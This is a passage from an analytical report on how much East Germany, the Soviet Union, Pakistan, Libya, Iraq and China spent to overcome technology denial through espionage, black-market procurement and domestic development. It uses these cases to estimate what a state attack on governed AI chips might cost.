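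East Germany spent much more on microelectronics than the value of the material the Stasi gave Zeiss. That material, delivered between 1977 and 1989, had an estimated value of just over 8 million West German marks, or about 35 million East German marks. Even if the "billions" the state spent on microelectronics were only two billion East German marks, the material's value would be less than 2 percent of that spending. The comparison is rough because it covers only one company's deliveries and uses their value rather than their cost.

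Theft also became more expensive as the technology advanced. The historian Kristie Macrakis told *Science* (as excerpted by OODA Loop) that the one-megabit chip required orders of magnitude more investment in spies and embargoed goods than earlier successes. In 1985, the CIA expected Soviet copying to become more expensive too. Soviet engineers had reproduced an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its model number, but newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections to trace and needed production steps that were much harder to master.

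### Whether the gains lasted

Macrakis called East Germany's computing effort a fiasco. Meyersson was more positive about espionage in general, but described it as a way to keep up rather than become a world leader. Both judgements fit the evidence. Espionage raised productivity while informants kept sending reports, but after German unification in 1990 East German companies lost those informants and had to compete with firms that had spent decades doing their own research. The engineers' skills may have lasted better, since Dresden later became a major centre of chip production.

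The Soviet results are harder to judge. The CIA credited smuggled equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. But Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer of its own. The estimates may differ because the CIA was judging what the best Soviet factories could make, while Sagdeev was judging what the industry could produce in quantity.

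More recent thefts have also harmed the victims more than they helped the countries behind them. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known incidents against American companies, and China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. The companies' revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years of a successful theft, and American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over a decade. Chinese exports in those industries showed no net gain. Export figures would not include products that China used at home or in its armed forces, which are the uses that matter most for a strategic technology.

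## Pakistan's purchase of centrifuge technology

In the 1970s, a Pakistani engineer brought home stolen designs for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Pakistan was much poorer than East Germany, which had an electronics industry that could use the chip designs its spies supplied, and it had to buy most of the centrifuge parts abroad. The United States and Britain tried to persuade other governments to block the sales, but Pakistan still had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s.

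A gas centrifuge is a slim cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, faster than the speed of sound. This pushes the heavier uranium-238 outwards, so the gas near the centre contains slightly more uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. One machine separates very little, so engineers link thousands of them and pass the gas from one to the next. The same machines can make power station fuel, which contains a few percent uranium-235, and weapons material, which contains about 90 percent. The Manhattan Project had abandoned the centrifuge, but by the 1970s Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, had a working version.

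### The theft from Urenco

In early 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war to India, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told the country's top scientists that they would build atomic weapons. He planned to use plutonium, and in October 1974 a French company agreed to build a plant at Chashma to extract it from used reactor fuel. The price was about $60 million, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984). The plant could have handled more than five times as much fuel as Pakistan's only power reactor produced. France stopped work on it in August 1978 under American pressure.

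By then Pakistan had another way to make bomb material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked since May 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. Within a week of starting, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He offered his services to Bhutto in September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

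The Dutch authorities became suspicious of A. Q. Khan, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to other work. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. The designs cost Pakistan almost nothing, since a Dutch company was paying his salary. The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan could use it to find companies that made parts its own factories could not.

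Pakistani officials started buying parts in August 1975, while A. Q. Khan was still in the Netherlands. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, independent of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. A retired Pakistani brigadier told the Los Angeles Times (*A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, 2005) that Khan had asked for "autonomy and an unlimited budget" and received both. The laboratory enriched its first uranium in April 1978 and built its main plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

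### Buying a plant in pieces

In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell equipment on a "trigger list" only to buyers that accepted international inspections. The list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use but left out "gray area" goods with other uses, such as inverters, the electronic devices that control the speed of a centrifuge's motor (National Security Archive, 2011). Many suppliers would sell Pakistan valves, tubes and inverters, although none would have sold it an enrichment plant without inspections.

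The table lists purchases that Spector describes and shipments that American diplomacy helped to stop. The stopped shipments come from Williamson (1981), *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, a secret memorandum by an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

| Item | Seller's country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High-vacuum valves | Switzerland | Delivered |
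| Unit that feeds uranium gas into the plant and collects it | Switzerland | Delivered, reportedly in three transport planes |
| More than 60 inverters | Britain | Delivered |
| 6,500 hardened steel tubes | Netherlands | Delivered, despite the Dutch government's concern |
| 10,000 bellows for centrifuges | France | 1,000 delivered, 9,000 stopped in 1979 |
| About 6,500 centrifuge rotors | Switzerland | First 500 seized in 1981 |

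Many suppliers were eager to sell to Pakistan. A. Q. Khan later told a Pakistani magazine that they had approached him with details of their machines and "begged us to purchase their goods".

Britain discovered the inverter sale in 1978, banned further exports and asked other governments to do the same, but it acted too late to stop a shipment. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters, according to the National Security Archive (2010). A few dozen samples were therefore enough to make later controls on them much less useful.

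Buyers were still using gaps in the lists a decade later. In 1987 American customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy for centrifuges. International controls listed tubes of this steel, but a seller of the plain bars Pervez wanted needed a licence only if it had reason to know that they were for enrichment (National Security Archive, 2013). The trial exhibits in the Wilson Center Digital Archive include an export application for about 25 tonnes at a total of roughly $260,000, a price too low to be a barrier for a state.

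Someone attacking governed AI chips would also rely largely on general-purpose equipment, such as the microscopes and ion-beam tools that chip companies use to find faults. Export controls on those tools would run into the same difficulty, because many legitimate customers need them.

### What the denial campaign achieved

Between November 1978 and August 1981, the United States sent about 300 démarches (formal diplomatic requests) asking other governments to block sales to Pakistan. According to Williamson, the United States wanted to exploit Pakistan's shortage of skilled engineers. Every part Pakistan had to make itself would occupy engineers it needed elsewhere, which would slow the whole programme.

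Williamson estimated that the campaign had delayed enrichment by about two years. Pakistan had responded with more elaborate purchasing schemes, using cover organisations in Europe, Canada and the Middle East. He said these had "substantially increased" the cost of critical parts, but gave no figure. His agency had initiated nearly all the démarches, so he had some interest in finding that they worked.

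American forecasts allow a rough check of Williamson's two-year delay. In January 1979, when the campaign had barely begun, US intelligence thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, but more likely in 1984. Pakistan had enough material for a weapon by 1983, according to the National Security Archive, or by the mid-1980s, according to Laufer. That is roughly when the forecast implied, so a two-year delay seems unlikely. But the forecast date may have been too late. In April 1978 the CIA had thought that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away, and its analysts had concentrated on plutonium. If US intelligence was still underestimating Pakistan in 1979, Williamson could be right.

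Other governments limited what the campaign could do. West German officials insisted that their controls were already adequate, although Pakistan had made significant purchases in their country. In *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959*, a letter he wrote as a British Foreign Office minister, Hurd (1979) argued for minimal export controls for the sake of the economy. He wanted officials to consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere before they added controls. This was a reasonable test for any one country, but if every supplier applied it, each could justify selling on the grounds that the others would.

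Pakistan still had to do some of the hardest work itself. Excessive vibration could make a centrifuge crash, and the stolen documents left out the Dutch solution, so A. Q. Khan's engineers had to find their own. By the 1990s, Khan's laboratory could make some centrifuge parts, though it had imported much of its equipment, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997).

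Other states denied Pakistan uranium more completely, but this mattered less. Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman (2009), in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, assume that the weapons programme had to rely on domestic ore, because Pakistan's known imports came with inspections. Pakistan's mines produced about 23 tonnes of uranium a year in the 1980s, containing some 160 kilograms of uranium-235. This was more than Kahuta could extract in a year, so the limited supply did not hold the plant back.

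### Sanctions and their waiver

The United States also tried to make the programme expensive by threatening to cut off Pakistan's aid. The Symington amendment, which Congress passed in 1976, barred economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing technology without opening all their nuclear sites to inspectors. That August Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered Bhutto 100 attack jets to give up the French plutonium plant, but Bhutto refused.

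The United States cut off aid in September 1977 over the French plant, restored it after France withdrew, and cut it again in April 1979 over Kahuta. In October 1978 American officials had been ready to approve $77 million in development and food aid and were considering another $40 million, which gives a rough idea of how much Pakistan stood to lose. Pakistan continued its centrifuge program anyway. Some State Department officials had proposed offering Pakistan $290 million in aid to stop, but their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never have agreed.

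After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Congress agreed to waive the Symington amendment. During the 1980s Pakistan received about $600 million a year in American aid, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pakistan kept buying parts abroad. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes an increase in secret purchasing that American intelligence noticed in 1982.

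Congress tried to restore some pressure in 1985. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the Solarz amendment required an end to aid if a recipient illegally bought bomb-related goods in the United States. The Pervez case seemed to meet the Solarz amendment's conditions. The State Department's head of intelligence wrote in a memorandum, *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment* (Abramowitz, 1987), that the purchasing network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". President Reagan continued the aid on grounds of national security.

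Prosecution was not much of a deterrent either. In 1984 American authorities caught Nazir Ahmed Vaid and two other Pakistanis trying to export 50 krytrons, fast switches that can help detonate a bomb. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, reports that an arms-control official suspected the State Department of influencing the outcome of Vaid's trial to avoid upsetting Pakistan, though the department's lawyers denied it.

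The United States reimposed sanctions in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and well after Pakistan had its material. Aid might have fallen then even without them. One year of US aid, $600 million, was more than Pakistani officials had asked for in 1975 to build the entire enrichment and weapons complex. If the United States had withheld this aid throughout the 1980s, the loss would have been by far the largest cost of the programme. A state that openly broke the protections on governed chips could likewise lose more in trade or aid than it spent on the attack. An attacker budget leaves out such losses, though they may influence whether the state attacks.

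### Where the $450 million figure comes from

The $450 million cited as the cost of Pakistan's nuclear programme comes from a 1975 funding request. The economist Asim Bashir Khan (2016), in *The Price of Nonconventional Security*, takes the figure from a 2006 article by M. A. Chaudhri in Pakistan's *Defence Journal*. Chaudhri wrote that on 15 February 1975 officials asked Bhutto to approve this sum for refining and converting uranium, a production complex at Dera Ghazi Khan, the centrifuge plant at Kahuta and a weapon-design programme.

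The figure is therefore an estimate from a plan for several facilities, not a record of what Pakistan spent on Kahuta. Officials drew up the plan ten months before A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan and three years before the country enriched any uranium, and Chaudhri described it three decades later. The estimate could have been far too low, as early estimates for the Manhattan Project were.

The economist also collects other estimates, including one by Hari Sud, a columnist for the website Ivarta. They differ enormously.

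| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhri | Request of 1975 for enrichment, conversion and weapon design | $450 million |
| A. Q. Khan | His laboratory's budget in 1990 | $20–25 million a year |
| A Pakistani official | Nuclear weapons and missiles over 32 years from the early 1970s | $3.2 billion |
| Sud | The nuclear programme in 1978–89 | $12 billion |

Sud's total is hard to believe. It includes $2 billion for the labour of 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years, or about $18,500 per person each year. The economist's own estimate for 2014–15, when wages were higher, is $381 million for 120,000 staff, or only about $3,200 each. Scientists earn more than the average employee, but those working a generation earlier probably didn't earn six times the 2014–15 average. Sud's average of $1 billion a year would also have been more than 3 percent of Pakistan's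 GDP.

A. Q. Khan's figure may be too low. He liked to boast of how much he had achieved with little, and other parts of the government probably paid some of his laboratory's costs. Asim Bashir Khan doubts the figure because the 1975 request was much larger, but the two are easier to reconcile than he suggests. The request covered several facilities, and spread over ten years it would come to $45 million a year, about twice the laboratory's annual budget.

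Spector said in MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) that an enrichment capacity "probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars". He was explaining why enrichment made no economic sense for a country with one power reactor, which could buy fuel more cheaply abroad.

A more recent Pakistani project also suggests that a plant alone need not cost billions. *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, by Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, cites government budget documents that put the cost of a planned enrichment plant at about $128 million, 39 percent of it in foreign currency. According to press reports, the plant's first phase would have several times the capacity that Kahuta had in the 1990s. But Pakistan's engineers now have decades of experience, and the final cost could be much higher, since the government had spent only 11 percent of the budget by mid-2017.

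### A range for Kahuta and for the whole effort

If A. Q. Khan's laboratory spent $20–25 million a year from 1976 to 1984, it needed about $200 million to produce a usable amount of weapons uranium. The full request of $450 million is a reasonable upper estimate for Kahuta because, although it may have been too optimistic about costs, it also covered other facilities. For the whole weapons effort, $450 million is better used as the lower estimate. The Pakistani official's total averages $100 million a year, or about $1 billion for 1975–84. This is more likely to be too high than too low, because the total includes missiles and spending was probably lower in the early years.

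| | Kahuta | Whole weapons effort |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost to 1984, in dollars of the time | $200–450 million | $450 million–$1 billion |
| Average share of GDP per year | 0.1–0.2% | 0.2–0.5% |

The shares assume that Pakistan's GDP averaged about $22 billion a year over the decade, at market exchange rates. They are averages, so spending in the peak year was probably a larger share. For comparison, the economist estimates the nuclear programme's running cost in 2014–15 at $1.1 billion, including civil nuclear power. That was closer to 0.4 percent of GDP than to the roughly 1 percent he gives, because Pakistan's GDP was by then well over $250 billion a year.

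Reliable staff numbers for the early years are missing. Sud gives a figure of 12,000 scientists and engineers for the 1980s, but it is part of the least credible cost estimate. The figure of 120,000 people dates from around 2011 and covers the production of warheads and missiles, so it is little help in estimating how many people Kahuta needed to get started.

Pakistan took seven to nine years to produce enough uranium for a weapon after A. Q. Khan's laboratory was founded in 1976, or nine to eleven years after his 1974 letter to Bhutto. Koch and Topping estimate that by the 1990s Kahuta had about 3,000 centrifuges and could make 55 to 95 kilograms of uranium for weapons a year, enough for three or four bombs if each needs, as they assume, 20 kilograms.

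Pakistan may have had bomb material slightly earlier. Mian and colleagues report that China apparently gave it 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1982, enough for two such bombs, along with 15 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. China also gave Pakistan the design of a warhead it had tested in 1966. This help would have reduced what Pakistan had to spend, but nobody has estimated its value.

The French plant gives some idea of how much denial cost Pakistan. If France had completed the contract, Pakistan could have had a way to make bomb material for about $60 million, at least $140 million less than Kahuta cost. The comparison is loose, partly because France had insisted on inspections, which Pakistan would have had to evade or break off. Pakistan had also begun buying centrifuge parts three years before France withdrew, so some of the money spent on Kahuta was for a second route that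 it wanted anyway.

### Money from abroad

Foreign governments may have paid for part of the programme. Spector reports that Libya is said to have agreed in 1973 to finance Pakistan's effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Libya gave Pakistan $150 million in economic aid and nearly $200 million for military purchases in 1975 and 1976. Five Arab countries and Iran together provided grants and loans worth nearly $1 billion between 1973 and mid-1976. These figures don't show how much went to the nuclear programme, and much of the money was for conventional arms. But aid for other purposes could have freed Pakistan's own money for the nuclear programme.

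Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported more specifically that Bhutto obtained $300 million from friendly Arab states for the project, but its account is weak evidence for such a large sum. It dates A. Q. Khan's letter to Bhutto to 1973, a year earlier than Laufer does. In July 1979, CIA analysts still treated funding from Islamic countries as a possibility. Reports that Libya secretly passed uranium from Niger to Pakistan also look doubtful, because international inspectors later accounted for all the uranium Libya had imported.

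### Whether the network made the bomb possible

Many accounts credit Pakistan's bomb to A. Q. Khan and his suppliers. A guest on a podcast from Quwa, a defence publication, argues instead that Pakistan built most of its nuclear fuel cycle through its own efforts. On this view, the usual account reduces decades of scientific work to Khan and the centrifuge.

Good evidence supports part of that argument. Pakistan had been searching for uranium since 1957. After Canada stopped supplying fuel for the power reactor at Karachi, Pakistani engineers produced their own test fuel in 1978. Williamson found that export controls had not seriously hindered the plant that converted uranium into gas for the centrifuges. The atomic energy commission, not A. Q. Khan's laboratory, developed the first generation of weapons.

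The argument is weaker for enrichment. Pakistan bought rotors, bellows, valves and inverters because it could not yet make them to the required standard, and it had no centrifuge design before the theft. Without the network, it would probably have returned to plutonium. Mian and colleagues date the start of work on its first plutonium-producing reactor, at Khushab, to 1986–87, and assume it had its first plutonium in 2000. If Pakistan had started such a reactor in 1976 and taken as long, it would have had plutonium in about 1990, roughly five to seven years after Kahuta produced enough uranium for a bomb. The delay could have been longer, because Khushab had secret Chinese help, according to Koch and Topping. It could have been shorter, because Pakistan had less reason to hurry with Khushab once it had enriched uranium.

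The network therefore probably affected when Pakistan got the bomb more than whether it did. In a testament written in prison in 1978, Bhutto said that wealth alone could not produce a nuclear capability, or every oil-exporting state would have one. He said he had given priority to training thousands of scientists abroad. A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuges to Libya, which had oil money but far fewer trained people.

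## Libya and Iraq: spending that produced no bomb

Libya and Iraq both spent heavily on enriching uranium, but neither made enough for a weapon. Looking only at successes, such as the Soviet Union and Pakistan, would overstate how reliably a determined state can turn spending into a bomb. Libya bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, who was selling through the network that had supplied Pakistan. Iraq built its own large electromagnetic enrichment plants and later added centrifuges with German help.

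### What Libya ordered and what arrived

A. Q. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people to run such a programme, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2008 report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. A foreign expert was already helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they still had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992.

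Libya made a deal with Khan in 1991. It received drawings and some components, which its officials thought were worth less than they had paid. A UN embargo in 1992 left much of the remaining equipment in storage in Dubai. In 1995 Libya went back to Khan's network, which sold it an older centrifuge, the L-1, and then a faster one, the L-2.

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Arrived | Result by the end of 2003 |
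|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Pilot plant | 20 assembled, parts for 200 more | Single machine tested in 2000, no complete cascade |
| L-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later 10,000 | 2 samples, then many parts but no rotating ones | No plant |
| Uranium gas | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | Unused, according to Libya |
| Weapon design | Documents | Late 2001 or early 2002 | No sign of any work on it |

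The L-2 order also included the pumps, pipes and electrical drives for a whole plant. Companies in 13 countries made or shipped the goods. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped the German ship BBC China, which was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and the United States removed the centrifuge equipment in January 2004. One container from the BBC China still reached Libya that March.

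Khan reportedly received more than $100 million from Libya, according to Laufer. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report includes no total. The full order may have cost much more. In December 2001 Khan's deputy agreed to pay a Malaysian company $13 million for 25,000 aluminium components, or $520 each. Laufer estimates that 10,000 centrifuges contain about a million parts, which at that price would cost $520 million. Many of the parts were probably smaller and cheaper, so $520 million is closer to an upper limit. Even $100 million is between a fifth and a half of what Kahuta probably cost Pakistan up to 1984, before adjusting for inflation.

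### Why nearly complete equipment was not enough

Libya spent its money mostly on purchases. The IAEA found in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) that nearly all of Libya's nuclear equipment came from abroad. Libya did little of the replication work that had taken up most of the Soviet and Pakistani effort.

One danger of buying on the black market is that the buyer cannot sue a supplier who delivers late or leaves something out. The missing rotors are the most demanding part of a centrifuge, and without them Libya's thousands of other L-2 parts were useless. Libya had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it obtained detailed designs for plants to handle reactor fuel, but the designs left out the most sensitive parts.

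Libya also had almost nothing to put into the centrifuges. It owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate but had no way to turn it into the gas that centrifuges use. A conversion plant it bought from a Japanese company in 1986 could not make the gas, and Libya never finished assembling the plant or ran it. Making the gas requires fluorine chemistry. In the mid-1980s Libya arranged a year's training in the subject abroad, but only four students went, and they stayed for three months.

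The lack of skilled people probably mattered most. Libya received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges in 1997 but did not successfully test even one until October 2000, while Khan's laboratory in Pakistan had enriched uranium within two years of its founding. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* describes Libyan scientists who often did not come to work and whom the regime could not easily replace. Some equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Staff left other machines in their boxes because they feared the unsteady power supply would ruin them.

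Libya might have done better with more time. The L-2 parts had been arriving in quantity for only a year when it gave up, and the missing rotors might have come later. But the L-1 is a fairer test, because Libya had parts for about 220 machines and still did not complete a cascade before it moved the equipment in 2002 for security reasons. The 2003 seizure therefore does not explain the failure, though it may have influenced the decision to stop.

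### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Later that year Iraqi scientists compared ways to enrich uranium and chose electromagnetic separation, the method of the American Y-12 plant. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, lists their reasons. The United States had declassified much of the technology, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and large static machines suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning centrifuges, which the scientists thought were too difficult.

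Electromagnetic separation also has high running costs, needs many workers and wastes uranium. Iraq accepted these drawbacks partly to avoid export controls, so part of its spending was a cost of denial, even though no supplier had refused it anything. Each separator needed a magnet weighing more than 50 tons. To hide its purchases, Iraq ordered the iron from European foundries as rough castings that would not look suspicious, then finished them at home.

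In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to build its first production plant, at Tarmiya. Iraqi builders copied the plans for a second at Ash Sharqat. The table compares Iraq's plans with its results. The number of working centrifuges comes from the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of the American-led investigation after the 2003 invasion, and the other figures are Albright's.

| Measure | Planned | Reached by January 1991 |
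|---|---|---|
| Large separators at Tarmiya | 70 | 8 |
| Small separators at Tarmiya | 20 | 0 |
| Output of the installed separators | Full design output | About 5% in the best month |
| Separators at Ash Sharqat | Copy of Tarmiya | 0, with buildings 80–90% complete |
| Working centrifuges | 1,000 | 1, on a test stand |

The whole electromagnetic programme produced about 1,300 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent at Tarmiya and 7 percent at the research centre. That material contained a little over 70 grams of uranium-235, about half a percent of what Iraq wanted for its first bomb.

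Inspectors at first thought Iraq had been much closer to a bomb. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 article by the inspectors Davis and Kay, estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Albright later went through the plants' monthly reports and found that inspectors had misread a key figure. Iraqi officials had given the "availability" of the separators at the research centre as 35 percent. Inspectors took this to mean the share of time the machines ran at full output, but it meant the share of each run spent collecting uranium, however little they collected. Albright concluded that Iraq could not have had enough material before mid-1993 using natural uranium, and would probably have needed at least another year or two.

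### What Iraq spent

Davis and Kay put the value of Iraq's whole nuclear weapons programme between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion, including equipment and staff. They cite Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991. Albright says that Iraq's five or more enrichment methods cost more than $1 billion. Albright's figure is compatible with the higher estimate because it is a minimum and covers only enrichment.

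Davis and Kay estimate that the Tarmiya complex would have cost $2 billion to $3 billion, but an Iraqi document that inspectors seized puts the Yugoslav contract at about $110 million, with another $55 million for the chemical buildings and power supply. Those sums exclude the separators, but 90 separators and their supporting equipment would have had to cost more than ten times as much as the buildings to reach even the lower estimate. Kay also testified only a few months after inspectors discovered the programme, when they were still overestimating its performance. The programme therefore seems more likely to have cost one to a few billion dollars than $10 billion, though nobody has published accounts that would settle the question.

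The staff estimates agree more closely. Davis and Kay count 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. In 1993 the CIA believed Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The Iraq Survey Group counts "several thousand personnel" at the end of the programme. The 20,000 workers may include people who built the plants or made parts in other factories. Albright thinks there were only a few hundred key people.

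Even the low estimate of $1 billion is as much as Pakistan probably spent on its whole weapons effort up to 1984. The money did not overcome Iraq's shortage of trained staff. Tarmiya already had too few in 1990, and Iraq postponed equipping Ash Sharqat partly because it could not train people for two sites at once.

### Rival teams and German experts

Iraq's leaders made the shortage worse by dividing the programme. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a British-trained physicist, ran the electromagnetic work. In August 1987 a rival group under Mahdi al-Ubeidy left Jaffar's organisation and came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to a personal conflict and to the group's doubts about Jaffar's method. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the programme, told Albright that al-Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium, failed, and then blamed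 Jaffar for not supporting him.

The rivalry also affected the technical work. In 1989 Jaffar's team sacrificed quantity to get 7.3 grams of highly enriched uranium from one small separator. Hamza called this a trick to quiet critics of a project that was far behind schedule. The production records support him, since the team made no more highly enriched uranium afterwards.

Al-Ubeidy's group turned to centrifuges and made little progress until it found German help. H+H Metalform, a German company that was already supplying Iraq's missile factories, introduced the group to specialists who had worked on early European centrifuges. In August 1988 one of them, Bruno Stemmler, brought secret drawings to Baghdad. He and a colleague, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 160 secret technical reports. The Iraqi engineers particularly valued Schaab because he was "very good with his hands". About 20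 Iraqis also took courses at a German company that built centrifuge cascades, where they secretly copied the pipe layout.

The group could not have done this with documents alone. Its own first centrifuges would not reach full speed, and its engineers did not understand why until they bought a German balancing machine and found that their rotating parts were badly made. With the German experts' help, they had reliable designs by 1990, about two years after they began work on this type of centrifuge.

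Iraq was still years away from having a centrifuge plant. According to Davis and Kay, it had bought enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough iron cores for 10,000 motors, but had only one working centrifuge. It had also ordered key parts for 50 prototypes from European companies, but tighter export controls kept it from getting all of them. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, H+H could not make rotors to the required specification.

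After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered scientists to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and build one bomb within six months. The project was several months behind schedule when American-led bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors then destroyed what remained, including more than 50,000 square metres of buildings. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports.

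Iraq is a less clear failure than Libya because the war stopped a programme that was late and badly organised but still improving. Davis and Kay thought Iraq's engineers were excellent, and Albright expected them to solve the separators' problems eventually.

### Kemp's argument that centrifuges are easy

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that supply controls are much less effective than governments think. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the US State Department, claims that almost any state can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. That technology has not changed, while ordinary machine tools and engineering skills have spread.

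His main evidence is the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes, including interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Secret American and British government studies had reached similar conclusions. Much of the necessary information had been public since 1960, when Gernot Zippe, who had helped develop the centrifuge in the Soviet Union, described a working design in an unclassified American report. Australia's programme started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

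*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), a blog post that cites Kemp's article, estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014. That is a tenth of the low estimate for Kahuta and a fifth of what Libya reportedly paid. Kahuta was a larger plant, and the $20 million probably leaves out the cost of failed designs, training and secrecy. But the gap also suggests that Pakistan and Libya paid a good deal for speed and for parts they could not make themselves.

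If Kemp is right, defeating a fixed technical barrier costs less as general skills improve. A governed AI chip already in use would also become less expensive to defeat, but this matters only for the few years the chip remains useful for frontier development.

### What the failures say about Kemp's argument

By the political scientist Jacques Hymans's count, half or more of the attempts to build nuclear weapons that began from 1970 onwards ended in clear failure, and those that succeeded mostly took much longer than their planners had expected. He blames rulers in developing countries who undermine the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. Iraq is one of his cases, and the split between Jaffar and al-Ubeidy fits his explanation well.

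Kemp partly agrees. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that institutional weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He adds that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Iraq's experience supports this, since export controls encouraged it to choose a method that needed even more of the trained people it lacked.

Kemp and Hymans also count different things. Kemp counts countries that developed a centrifuge, most of which never tried to build a bomb. Developing one machine is much easier than running a plant. An American study in 1960 had already identified connecting large numbers of centrifuges as a major part of the work, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The countries Kemp counts as successes also include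 Italy and Sweden, where a small team could rely on good universities and workshops. A team of the same size in Libya would have had much less support.

Kemp's argument is therefore strongest for states with capable engineers and competent managers, and weakest for states that have money but lack such people. A country with its own semiconductor laboratories would be in the first group, so Libya's failure is little reason to expect it to fail in attacking governed AI chips. A rich country that imports both its chips and the people who run them would be closer to Libya, and a large budget would be a much weaker guide to what it could do.

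## China's chip funds and its effort to build lithography machines

China has the trained engineers that Libya lacked, and far more money than Pakistan or Iraq. Since 2014 it has committed 686.7 billion yuan (about $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate) to a national fund for its chip industry. That sum is a poor measure of the cost of beating American export controls, because much of the money supports ordinary chips that nobody was withholding, and the fund is older than the main controls. China's secret project to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is a better guide to what China will do to overcome a specific barrier, although nobody has published its budget.

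### What the controls deny China

The controls cover both finished AI chips and the machines that make them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Washington still allowed Nvidia's H200 processor into China case by case, but Congress was close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

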